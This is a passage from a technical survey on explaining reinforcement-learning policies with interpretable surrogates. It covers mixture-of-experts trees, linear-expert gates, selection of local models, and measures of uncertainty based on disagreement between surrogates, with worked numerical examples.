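Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem. They interpret hᵢⱼ as the probability that expert j produced the recorded label, given the input and the label. Suppose the gate gives two trees equal weight in a state, and the trees give "left" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the recorded action is "left", the responsibilities are 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 and 0.25. If the recorded action is "right", they are 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125 and 0.875.

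**Tree fitting.** Each tree then trains on all the pairs, weighted by its responsibilities. Tree-fitting algorithms choose tests that make the resulting groups as uniform as possible, and a common measure of mixture within a group is the Gini index, G = 1 − Σₐ pₐ², where pₐ is the share of pairs with action a. Vasic and colleagues replace the plain share with a weighted one. For a set U of pairs at some node of tree j,

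p̂ₐ = Σ_{i∈U} 1[aᵢ = a] hᵢⱼ / Σ_{i∈U} hᵢⱼ.

If a node holds two left pairs and two right pairs with the responsibilities above, the ordinary Gini index is 0.5. For the first tree, the left pairs have a total weight of 1.5 and the right pairs 0.25, so the weighted share of left is 0.86 and the index falls to 0.24. For the second tree, the share of left is only 0.22. The leaves use these weighted shares as their action probabilities, so the same four pairs make the first tree favour left and the second favour right.

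**Gate update.** Finally, the algorithm adjusts the gate to increase Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ log gⱼ(sᵢ). One gradient step with step size λ works out to

θⱼ ← θⱼ + λ Σᵢ [hᵢⱼ − gⱼ(sᵢ)] sᵢ.

If a tree's responsibility for a state exceeds its current weight there, as in the example (0.75 against 0.5), the step tends to raise that tree's weight in similar states. Over many rounds, the trees specialise and the gate learns where each one fits the data best. Vasic and colleagues run this procedure inside VIPER in place of fitting a single tree.

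The soft mixture blends every tree's output, so a full explanation of one decision involves all the trees and all the weights. MoËT also has a hard version, which uses only the tree with the largest weight. Since all the weights have the same denominator and the exponential function preserves order, that tree is the one with the largest θⱼ·s. A person can find it by comparing a few weighted sums, then follow one path through it. Vasic and colleagues expected this change to make little difference, because training tends to give one tree a weight close to 1.

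### What MoËT gains over a single tree

The advantage is greatest in a small grid world. An agent starts at a random position in an N × N grid and must leave by doors on the left or right side. The best policy is to go left from any cell below the diagonal and right from any cell above it. Vasic and colleagues fitted a single VIPER tree and the mixture to this policy. Both reproduced it exactly, but the VIPER tree had to approximate the diagonal with horizontal and vertical cuts, so it needed 9 nodes for a 5 × 5 grid and 21 for a 10 × 10 grid. The mixture needed 3 nodes at every size: the gate, one leaf for left and one for right. For the smallest grid, the gate's boundary was 1.06x + 1.11y = 4, which is close to the diagonal.

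The example suits the gate perfectly, and the resulting mixture contains no real trees, since each expert is a single leaf. The same is true of the line model for cart-pole described earlier, which had higher action fidelity than a VIPER tree. It was a MoËT mixture of two single-leaf experts, and Vasic and colleagues reduce it to one line: push right if

2.18x + 7.22ẋ + 20.64θ + 25.33θ̇ > −1,

and otherwise push left. The higher fidelity is evidence that a slanted boundary describes this policy better than a staircase does. It says little about the benefit of combining trees.

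The other environments are a better test of mixtures. For a fair comparison, Vasic and colleagues first increased the depth of VIPER's trees until performance stopped improving, at depth 8 for cart-pole, 20 for LunarLander and 30 for Pong. They trained at least five trees at every depth and compared the best trees with the best mixtures. On LunarLander, hard mixtures reached a return of over 260, while VIPER trees reached about 215. Mixtures also had higher fidelity. On Pong, all the methods reached the maximum score, but the mixtures matched more of the original agent's actions. On Mountain Car, there were still some VIPER trees that no other model beat on both return and fidelity.

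The LunarLander returns require careful interpretation because the original agent averaged only 190.9. Both types of surrogate scored higher, the mixture by about 70 points. The mixture must therefore act differently from the agent in some states that affect the return, even though its fidelity was higher than the tree's.

A hard mixture is also suited to formal verification. Without the exponentials, the gate is a set of linear comparisons, which an automated theorem prover can handle together with the trees. For cart-pole, Vasic and colleagues used a linear approximation of the physics to check whether the pole stays within a fixed angle for ten steps, and every mixture they checked passed. Verification took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected the time more than the depth of the trees did.

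### Simpler experts with hard gates

A mixture can include experts other than trees, and they can be of different types. Chatterjee and colleagues combine trees with linear support vector machines, which draw straight boundaries, and quadratic discriminants, which draw curved ones. They reason that a tree needs too many splits in a region where the true boundary is a slanted line. In the earlier LunarLander results, the best type of surrogate depended on the policy, so it is plausible that the best type could also differ between regions of a single policy. However, Chatterjee and colleagues trained their mixtures as classifiers on labelled data and did not use them to imitate policies. As classifiers, the mixtures performed about as well as tree-only mixtures and random forests.

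In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) imitate policies using linear functions as experts. Their tasks have continuous actions, so each function outputs a value, such as how hard to push, rather than a choice among discrete actions. The gate is a set of reference points in the state space. Each state is assigned to its nearest point, and the linear function attached to that point determines the action.

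The algorithm begins with a single function for all states and adds others where they seem necessary. In each round, it does the following:

1. Fit every linear function to the recorded actions in its region.
2. In each region, find the states that lie farther than a set distance from the reference point.
3. Among these, select the states in which the function's action has the lowest value Q(s,a), as estimated during the original policy's training.
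4. Group the selected states into clusters and place new reference points at the cluster centres.

A low value is an imperfect sign that the surrogate is imitating the original policy badly. If a lander is about to crash whatever it does, every action has a low value, including the one the original policy would take. The gap between the values of the surrogate's action and the original policy's action would distinguish such states from those in which the surrogate makes a mistake.

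Even so, the selection reduced the number of functions considerably. Deproost and colleagues compared it with random placement of new points, averaging over 20 runs:

| Task | Original return | Return, value-guided | Functions | Return, random | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
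| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

On the first three tasks, the value-guided surrogates earned 89% to 97% of the original policy's return. On BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot walks over uneven ground, they earned 72% with more than a hundred functions. These figures don't measure how closely the surrogates' actions matched the policy's.

With few functions, the method can give a clear account of a policy. One Mountain Car surrogate has only three regions, which form nearly parallel strips. In the middle strip, around the bottom of the valley, the force is

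F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567,

where x is the car's position and v its velocity. At x = −0.573, a stationary car gets a force of about −0.51, which pushes it left and up the nearer slope. When it comes back through the same point at a velocity of 0.02, the force is about +0.29, which speeds it up to the right. The formula thus captures the strategy of rocking back and forth to gain momentum. In the strip nearest the goal, the surrogate simply applies full force to the right.

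The explanation is less clear for LunarLander. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight, because whether a state belongs to a region depends on its distance to all the neighbouring reference points. With about 56 points in eight dimensions, a person can look up which function applies to a given state but can hardly picture the region where that function applies.

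*SMOSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti et al., 2025) avoids the distance calculation by using a linear gate, like MoËT's, to select one of eight linear experts at each step. It trains the experts and the gate together on the task's rewards, so the mixture is the policy and not a surrogate. A penalty during training discourages the gate from relying on a few experts. After training, SMOSE fits surrogates only to the gate, using one small decision tree per expert to predict whether that expert should be in control.

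On simulated robot tasks, SMOSE's scores ranged from close to those of a large neural network to well below them. On a walking task, SMOSE scored 4,224 using only 360 parameters for each decision, while a network with 73,484 parameters scored 4,358. On a running task, SMOSE scored 7,310, compared with the network's 11,810. It beat the earlier interpretable methods on five of six tasks but lost to them on the sixth, a swimming task.

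Vincze and colleagues interpret all eight experts for Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. Each expert is two short formulas, one for the torque on each joint. Some formulas are hard to make sense of on their own. In the researchers' reading, one expert moves the arm away from the target, as do most terms of another. They suggest this probably builds momentum for other experts to use. Explaining the arm's behaviour therefore requires knowing both what each expert does and the order in which the gate calls them during a movement.

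### Selecting a few local models from many

MoËT and similar methods learn their experts and gate together. Another approach starts with a large collection of finished explanations and keeps the most useful ones. Many explanation methods fit a separate simple model around each data point, which produces hundreds of local models for one classifier. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) observed that many of these models are redundant, because a model fitted around one point often works almost as well for others.

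ExplainReduce applies every local model gᵢ to every data point xⱼ and records the error relative to the original model's output. A local model is adequate for a point if its error is at most ε. The coverage of a set S of local models is the share of points for which at least one member is adequate:

C(S, ε) = (1/n) |{ j : min_{i∈S} error(gᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε }|.

To choose k models, the algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the model that increases coverage most. Suppose model A is adequate for 60 points, B for 50 and C for 30, and that A covers 40 of B's points but none of C's. After choosing A, the algorithm picks C, which adds 30 points, over B, which adds only 10. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this greedy procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Seppäläinen and colleagues offer two other objectives, one that minimises the average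 error and one that balances error with coverage.

They tested the method on 12 regression and classification datasets but not on policies. Five local models often matched or beat the accuracy of 500. In one case, they reduced 500 local explanations of a classifier for particle-collision data to four logistic regressions whose coefficients agreed with physical theory. For an agent, the equivalent would be a few simple rules, each fitted around one recorded state and valid for many others.

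The difficulty is deciding which of the selected models to use for a new point. A point counts as covered if any selected model fits it, which is easy to check when the original model's output is already known. For a new point, ExplainReduce uses the model assigned to the nearest training point. On a census dataset, a single linear model for all the data had a lower test error than even the full set of local models, although it was adequate for only about 60% of the training points. A likely reason is that the nearest-point rule often picked the wrong local model when a good one was available. High coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a small set of models predicts well.

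### Whether the combined probabilities measure uncertainty

Because these ensembles combine several opinions, it is tempting to treat their output as a measure of uncertainty. But the same output can arise in quite different ways. An ensemble might give "left" a probability of 0.6 for any of these reasons:

- All ten trees in a bagged ensemble give left a probability of 0.6, perhaps because the recorded actions in that region were mixed.
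- Six trees are certain of left and four are certain of right, because they grew from different samples.
- A gate gives a weight of 0.6 to a tree that always pushes left and 0.4 to a tree that always pushes right.

Combining the predictions discards the information needed to tell these cases apart, so one would have to examine the individual surrogates. The next section covers the spread between them.

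A gate's weight gⱼ(s) is the estimated probability that tree j is the right surrogate for state s, which can differ sharply from the policy's own probabilities. In the 5 × 5 grid world, suppose the published coefficients give the difference between the two trees' gate scores. In the cell with x = 2 and y = 1, just below the diagonal, the difference is 1.06 × 2 + 1.11 × 1 − 4 = −0.77. The soft mixture then gives left a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.77)) ≈ 0.68 and right 0.32, although the original policy goes left from every cell below the diagonal. The 0.68 reflects how close the cell is to the gate's boundary and how steeply the gate's weights change there.

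Hard selection discards even this information. It treats a state just inside a region the same as a state deep within it, and the output doesn't show that a slightly different state would have gone to another expert. This applies to the hard version of MoËT, to the nearest-point gates of Deproost and colleagues and ExplainReduce, and to SMOSE. During training, SMOSE's experts also add random variation to their actions and learn how much to add, but Vincze and colleagues remove this variation before evaluating the finished policy.

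The training labels impose a more basic limit. Suppose a policy pushes left with probability 0.6 in some small region, and the dataset contains 100 states from that region. If each label is the policy's most likely action, all 100 labels say left. Every bootstrap sample then contains only left labels for that region, so a tree that isolates the region gives left a probability of 1, and so does the average of a thousand such trees. Boosting also drives the probability towards 1, because the residuals stay positive while the probability is below 1.

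Recording the actions that the policy draws fixes part of the problem, but the method of combination still matters. Suppose 60 of the 100 labels are "left". If each tree outputs the share of left labels in its leaf, the average will be close to 0.6. If each tree instead casts a single vote for its majority action, about 97% of the trees will vote left, because that is how often a bootstrap sample of 100 such labels has a left majority. The 97% measures how confident one can be that left is the more common action, and it greatly overstates the policy's probability of pushing left.

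A more direct solution is to record the policy's probabilities and include each state in the dataset once per action, weighted by π(a|s). The state in the example then appears with the label "left" at weight 0.6 and "right" at weight 0.4. Bagging, boosting and MoËT's tree fitting can all use such weights. A soft mixture might reproduce the split with leaves that contain both probabilities, or with a gate that divides its weight between an always-left tree and an always-right tree. With such a gate, switching to hard selection would leave only the always-left tree, so a hard mixture needs experts that output probabilities themselves.

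None of this addresses uncertainty in the explanation, and selecting a few models can make that uncertainty harder to see. ExplainReduce starts with many local models that explain the same point about equally well, which is evidence that the explanation is not unique, and then discards most of them. Seppäläinen and colleagues propose, as future work, gathering every adequate local model for a given point and treating the range of their coefficients as a confidence interval for the explanation.

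## Using disagreement between surrogates as a measure of doubt

If several surrogates of the same policy disagree, part of the explanation depends on how they were fitted rather than on the policy. The amount of disagreement is therefore an estimate of how uncertain the explanation is. Most methods that use disagreement this way were developed for classifiers, usually to explain one prediction at a time, but they also apply to policies because choosing an action in a given state is a classification problem.

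### Refitting and comparing

For a policy, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the policy for many episodes and record the states, along with the action probabilities if they are available.
2. Draw a new sample of episodes with replacement, or keep the data and change the model family, the depth limit or the fitting algorithm.
3. Fit a surrogate, and repeat step 2 until there are, say, 200 surrogates.
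4. Give every surrogate the same test states and record where the predictions differ.
5. Compare the surrogates' structure, such as the feature that each tree tests first, or the sign and size of each linear coefficient.

Step 2 samples whole episodes because consecutive states are nearly identical. If it sampled individual states instead, almost every sample would contain a close copy of every situation, and the surrogates would agree more than they should.

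It helps to vary the sample and the model family separately. A longer recording should reduce disagreement between surrogates fitted to different samples, but it may not reduce disagreement between model families, such as that between the tree and the logistic regression in ReShap's LunarLander example.

Steps 4 and 5 can also give different results. Suppose one cart-pole tree tests whether the pole's angle is positive and then whether its angular velocity is positive, while another applies the same tests in the opposite order. The two trees can have the same four leaves and make the same prediction everywhere, but someone who compared only their first tests would conclude that they rely on different features.

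*Approximation Trees* (2018) addresses unstable structure while the tree is growing. At each node, the method runs a statistical test of whether the same split would be chosen again on new data. If the test is inconclusive, the method queries the original model on more artificial inputs until one split is chosen consistently. According to the paper, many surrogate trees may reflect the particular data used to build them more than the model they are supposed to explain.

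### Separating disagreement from randomness

Suppose that B surrogates give action a the probabilities π̂₁(a|s), …, π̂_B(a|s) in some state, with average π̄(a|s). The average alone does not reveal whether the surrogates agree, but one can find out by comparing entropies. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a).

With two actions, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one action is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. One can define disagreement as the average KL divergence of the surrogates from their own average:

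I = (1/B) Σ_b Σₐ π̂_b(a|s) log₂ [π̂_b(a|s) / π̄(a|s)].

The logarithm of the ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the formula splits into two parts. The part with log₂ π̂_b(a|s) is minus the average entropy of the individual surrogates. In the part with log₂ π̄(a|s), averaging π̂_b(a|s) over the surrogates gives π̄(a|s), which leaves the entropy of the average. Rearranging gives

H(π̄) = (1/B) Σ_b H(π̂_b) + I.

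The total entropy is thus the average member entropy plus the disagreement, I. The disagreement is also called mutual information because it measures how much one learns about the predicted action, on average, from knowing which surrogate made the prediction.

The table applies the formula to three ensembles with the same average. Its last column gives the variance of the probabilities, an alternative measure of disagreement.

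| Surrogates' probabilities of left | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.107 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the top row, the three entropies are 0.469, 1 and 0.469. Their average is 0.646, which leaves 0.354 for disagreement.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the identity to a 1965 book on information theory and credits work from 2018 with popularizing it in machine learning. *probly* (2026) describes it as standard practice. In this literature, the average entropy of the members represents aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the outcome itself), and their disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). For surrogates, the two would represent randomness in the policy and uncertainty in the explanation,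 respectively.

The correspondence fails if the surrogates output single actions, because their average entropy is then always zero. If a policy pushes left half the time and the trees learn from its sampled actions, about half of them may predict left and half right, so the policy's randomness appears entirely as disagreement. The surrogates need to output probabilities, such as the frequency of each action in a leaf.

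Surrogates that are too simple cause the opposite error. Like the logistic regression in the lander example, they can give intermediate probabilities even where the policy is deterministic, and their entropy can then be mistaken for randomness in the policy. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) observed that the average entropy of an ensemble's members fell considerably when they gave each member more capacity. Anyone who can query the policy's probabilities should therefore measure its randomness directly.

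Wimmer and colleagues also argue that mutual information measures conflict, not ignorance. If the probabilities that an ensemble's members give to left are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as they might be when nothing is known, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members are certain of left and the other half of right. For spreads of the same width, the measure also depends on where the probabilities lie. An even spread from 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.04 bits, and one from 0.45 to 0.85 gives 0.08.

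Partly for these reasons, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) measures disagreement by the variance of the probabilities, which is 0.013 for both of those ranges. However, variance is also highest when half the models give an action probability 1 and the other half give it probability 0. For surrogates this is arguably the right ranking, because the two halves would give people contradictory explanations.

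### Local explanations with error bars

Much of the work on disagreement between surrogates builds on LIME, a 2016 method for explaining a single prediction. LIME generates random variations of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Because the variations are random, two runs on the same input can produce different explanations.

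Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, ran LIME many times and compared how the runs ranked the features. In their main experiment, an ensemble of five neural networks classified small photographs, and each feature was one of eight regions of the image. Each of K surrogates ranks the M features from the smallest coefficient to the largest, which gives a table of K rows and M columns. The average of a column is the feature's mean rank. To see how far the surrogates agree about that feature, Schulz and colleagues use a measure called ordinal consensus, which comes from the sociologist R. K. Leik. If F_k is the share of surrogates that give the feature a rank of k or lower, then

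C = 1 − [2/(M − 1)] Σ_{k<M} min(F_k, 1 − F_k).

Cart-pole has four features. If every surrogate gives the angle the same rank, each F_k is 0 or 1, so C = 1. If half the surrogates rank it lowest and half rank it highest, each F_k is 0.5 and C = 0. If the four ranks are equally common, C is 1/3, and this value approaches 0.5 as the number of features grows. The mean rank is 2.5 in both the polarised and the evenly spread case, so it does not distinguish them. Schulz and colleagues also report Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all the rankings at once and runs from 0 to 1.

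Agreement increased when each surrogate learned from more variations of the image. Adding more surrogates did not increase agreement but made its estimate more precise. Rankings discard the size of the coefficients, so two nearly equal coefficients that keep swapping ranks can lower the consensus even though the explanation has barely changed.

Resampling at a single scale can miss a larger source of doubt, which is the choice of scale. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) explained one decision of a neural network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. They drew points from a circle around the input and fitted a logistic regression, repeating this 500 times for each of many radii. As the radius grew, the surrogates became less accurate, and the mean coefficient of one feature changed from negative to positive. Someone who resampled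 at only one radius could therefore have concluded with confidence that the feature had a negative effect or a positive one, depending on the radius.

Fitting hundreds of surrogates is costly if each needs new queries to a large network. Bayesian versions of LIME instead fit one model that gives a probability distribution over the coefficients. In BayesLIME, introduced by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, the classifier's output y for a variation z is

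y = φ·z + ε.

Here φ contains the coefficients and ε is an error term whose variance is larger for variations farther from the original input. If distances are weighted as in LIME, the mean of the distribution over φ equals LIME's coefficients, and the spread gives an interval around each one. In an example from a criminal-justice dataset, the intervals overlapped after 100 variations, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000 variations, one feature clearly ranked first. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many variations.

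Slack and colleagues checked whether 95% intervals based on 100 variations contained the coefficients they obtained from 10,000 variations. The intervals contained them 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. The test covers only sampling error, because the reference coefficients come from the same type of linear model.

BayLIME, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) developed independently, adds prior knowledge, such as explanations of similar inputs or the output of another explanation method. With one feature and equal weights w for all n variations, its estimate is

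[λμ₀ + αwnβ] / (λ + αwn),

where β is the coefficient from the new data, μ₀ is the prior estimate, λ is the confidence in the prior and α is the precision of the new data. If λ = 200 and αwn = 100, the prior contributes two thirds of the result.

Zhao and colleagues explained the same house-price predictions 200 times and measured agreement with Kendall's W. Without informative priors, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME. Strong priors raised the agreement because the prior is the same in every run. Such agreement is not evidence that an explanation is right, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". They reply that a prior is evidence like any other, and that one needs a reason to discard it. Even a poor prior helped in one of their tests, where the task was to locate a hidden trigger that made a network misclassify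 road signs. The prior, from a detection tool, had no overlap with the true trigger on average, yet BayLIME's overlap was 0.406, slightly better than LIME's 0.385.

### Rules that change with the neighbourhood

The choice of neighbourhood is a particular problem for rules, because people tend to read them as true everywhere. Suppose one local explanation of a cart-pole policy is "IF the angle is positive THEN push right", and another, fitted around a different state, is "IF the angular velocity is negative THEN push left". Each may be accurate near its own state, but they contradict each other when the pole leans right and is swinging back left.

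*Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Computational Science, describes a way to measure and reduce such contradictions. The method starts with one rule per data point and looks at each point's k nearest neighbours. Two rules contradict each other if they predict different classes and their overlap in the neighbourhood is large enough. The overlap is the number of neighbours that both rules cover divided by the number that at least one covers. If one rule covers 12 neighbours, the other covers 10, and both cover 6 of the same ones, the overlap is 6/16 = 0.375. The method multiplies the overlap by a factor between 0.5 and 1, which is higher if the rules use the same features and also depends on their confidence. A rule's score is the sum of these products over all contradicting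 neighbours, divided by k.

To repair a contradiction, the method fits a tree with a single test to the points that both rules cover and adds that test to the broader rule as an extra condition. It makes the change only if the rule still covers the data point it was meant to explain.

Bobek and Mozolewski tried this on classifiers for six standard datasets, in 1,350 settings overall. The contradiction score fell by 10.58% on average, with reductions ranging from 5.68% to 13.47% across the datasets. The F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy, rose by 0.12%. They call this score fidelity, but they computed it against the datasets' true labels, so it does not show that the repaired rules match the classifiers as well as before.

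The effect was larger in a case study of a coal-mining machine, where the expert-written rules were fixed and only the extracted rules could shrink. The contradiction score fell by 69% and F1 rose by 15.3%. Agreement with experts is useful in a control room, but an explanation adjusted towards the experts' rules could hide cases where the classifier departs from expert practice.

A repaired rule set also doesn't show that another neighbourhood would have led to different rules, so the score from before the repair is the one to use for judging how uncertain the explanation is. Bobek and Mozolewski say that an explanation should ideally state the region where its rule holds, but that such regions are rarely easy to show when there are many features.

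### When the surrogates agree and are wrong

All these methods measure how much surrogates differ from each other, which is not the same as how much they differ from the policy. An identity in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the relationship precise. With the policy π as the reference, it reads

(1/B) Σ_b KL(π̂_b‖π) = I + KL(π̄‖π).

The left side, the surrogates' average divergence from the policy, equals their disagreement plus a systematic gap between their average and the policy. If every surrogate gives left a probability of 0.5 and the policy's probability is 0.9, the disagreement is 0 but the gap is 0.74 bits. The gap is infinite if the surrogates give some probability to an action that the policy never takes. Squared error stays finite. The average squared difference from the policy's probability is the variance of the surrogates' probabilities plus the squared error of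 their average, which is 0 + 0.16 in this example.

Surrogates can share an error for several reasons:

- **Shared features.** If a policy responds to the pole's angular velocity but every surrogate sees only the angle, they may all predict a push to the right while the policy pushes left to slow a fast swing.
- **Shared data.** If the cart never came near the end of the track in the recording, every tree may apply its nearest leaf there, and the trees can agree about situations for which they have no evidence.
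- **Shared limits.** If all the trees have a depth of one, none can reproduce a slanted boundary.

More data does not remove this last kind of error. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of variations grows, the uncertainty about LIME's coefficients shrinks to zero, while the error term converges to the bias of the linear model. So the intervals around the coefficients can be very narrow even if a linear model describes the classifier badly. BayesLIME estimates the error term separately, so a person can check both the intervals and the error.

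If the policy has only two actions, we can calculate how many errors a comparison misses. Suppose a deterministic policy has two surrogate trees, each wrong in 3% of test states, and the trees disagree in 5%. Exactly one tree is wrong wherever they disagree. The two error rates add up to 6%, and the extra 1% comes from states where both trees are wrong. Those states are counted twice, so they make up 0.5% of the test states. In 10,000 test states, the comparison would reveal the 500 where one tree is wrong but miss the 50 where both are.

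Only querying the policy can reveal those 50 errors, but disagreement is still useful for choosing queries. Slack and colleagues directed LIME's queries towards variations where the surrogate's prediction was most uncertain. For images of French bulldogs, their measure of explanation quality stabilised within a couple of hundred queries, compared with more than 1,000 for random sampling.

### What requires several trained policies

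Disagreement between surrogates of a single policy does not measure how random that policy is. If a deterministic policy switches from left to right at some boundary, its surrogates may place that boundary in slightly different positions and so disagree near it. Surrogates can also agree perfectly that a random policy pushes left half the time.

Disagreement between surrogates also doesn't measure how well training has established which action is best. A fixed policy gives the same probabilities however many surrogates one fits to it. One has to train several policies and compare them to find out whether different training data or a different reward would have led to another choice. Schulz and colleagues separated doubt due to sampling from doubt due to training for their image classifier. To measure the effect of sampling, they ran LIME 100 times with new variations of the image and averaged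 the five networks' predictions each time. They then kept the variations fixed and drew each prediction from a randomly chosen network. The coefficients still varied, but only because the networks had learned different things.

*Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the policies of generative flow networks, which build an object step by step and are trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. In one task, the policy designs a chemical reaction by choosing a catalyst, a base, an aryl halide and an additive. The reward is the yield predicted by a neural network trained on a random 30% of 4,599 reactions. A different 30% gives a different reward and therefore a different policy.

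The researchers trained 50 policies and summarised each one's reward function in five numbers, μ₁ to μ₅. For each step of one chosen sequence of decisions, they then fitted a polynomial that predicts action probabilities from these numbers:

log(p_k/p_K) ≈ Σⱼ cⱼ φⱼ(μ).

Here p_k is the probability of option k, p_K is that of a reference option, and the φⱼ are standard polynomials chosen so that their contributions to the variance add up. This representation is called a polynomial chaos expansion. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance due to that input alone. It equals the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms containing only that input, divided by the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms except the constant. If the coefficients are 3 for a term in μ₁, 1 for a term in μ₂ and 1 for their product, μ₁ alone accounts for 9/11, or 82%, of the variance.

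The total variance was about 71 for the choice of catalyst and 179 for the additive. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues conclude that the catalyst recommendations reflect real chemistry, while the additive recommendations depend on which reactions were in the training data. The conclusion about additives is better supported than the one about catalysts. All 50 predictors had the same design and learned from parts of the same dataset, so a bias in it could make them agree on the wrong catalyst. If the total adds up the variance of all the options, the additive figure may also be higher partly because there were 24 additives and only four catalysts.

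To test the polynomials, the researchers trained another 100 policies. The predicted 95% ranges contained these policies' probabilities essentially always for the catalyst and the base, 97% of the time for the aryl halide, and 77% of the time for the additive, the step with the most variation. Each polynomial has 56 terms, more than the number of policies used to fit it. Its average error was 0.153, compared with 0.027 for a Gaussian process, a slower statistical model.

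These polynomials describe how a policy would change if its reward changed, while the surrogates in earlier sections describe how a policy chooses actions from states. A person would read the Sobol indices rather than the 56 coefficients, and would need a new set of polynomials for a different sequence of decisions.

### Equally good surrogates and badly fitted ones

Some surrogates disagree because one of them is bad. The linear regressions that failed on LunarLander, for example, are poor evidence that the policies there have several good explanations. To exclude such cases, one can restrict the comparison to a Rashomon set, the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 and, as *Can we Agree?* (2023) recounts, took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four accounts of the same crime differ. *Metamorphic Testing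 with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set by a relative tolerance ε. If L(g) is the loss of surrogate g and L* is the lowest loss found, the set is

R(ε) = {g : L(g) ≤ (1 + ε)L*}.

The loss should measure how much a surrogate differs from the policy in held-out states that the policy visits. The tolerance should be no smaller than the differences the test can detect. With 1,000 independent test states and an action fidelity of 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a surrogate that scores 94.5% is not clearly worse than one that scores 95%. Which surrogates fall within the tolerance also depends on the measure, since surrogates with the same action fidelity can have very different log-losses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such conflicts between criteria reflect choices that the general idea of faithfulness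 leaves open.

The best surrogate must also be good in absolute terms. If every depth-2 tree matches the policy in only 60% of states, a Rashomon set of such trees contains equally bad explanations.

High fidelity limits how much surrogates can differ in their predictions, but not in their structure. Two surrogates that each match the policy's most likely action in 98% of states can disagree with each other in at most 4% of states. Yet if two features always rise and fall together in the recorded states, one good surrogate can use only the first feature and another only the second. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that equally accurate surrogates of a physical system can support conflicting physical explanations in this way.

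The range of a feature's importance across the whole Rashomon set, which *Position* (2024) calls model class reliance, is a useful summary. If the range for angular velocity runs from 0.3 to 0.5, every good surrogate uses that feature. If it runs from 0 to 0.5, at least one good surrogate ignores it, and the claim that the policy relies on angular velocity would need other evidence.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, demonstrated the effect for policies. They computed an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs before running out of fuel, then trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, changing only the random starting point. They used a model checker, which computes every state a policy can reach and with what probability, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically on the task. These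 networks still differed in how sensitive their outputs were to each feature. Among the 21 whose rankings the paper lists, the most important features varied little in rank. Fuel, for example, was second or third in all of them, while one coordinate of the passenger's destination ranged from sixth to ninth.

The experiment shows how to distinguish models that fit the recorded behaviour equally well, although these imitators are not readable surrogates. Gross and colleagues took five of the identical networks and increased the number of jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all the jobs.

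| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a policy can still be queried, one could test its readable surrogates by finding unfamiliar states where they disagree, querying the policy there, and discarding the surrogates that predict its action incorrectly. The test is less relevant to choosing an explanation if the policy will never encounter such states.

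## Extracting rules that state action probabilities

Probabilistic rules can describe a stochastic policy with statements such as "IF the pole is almost upright THEN push left 60%, right 40%". But a rule can also contain percentages because its condition is too broad or because two actions have similar values, so what a percentage means depends on how the method computed it.

### Action frequencies in the leaves of a tree

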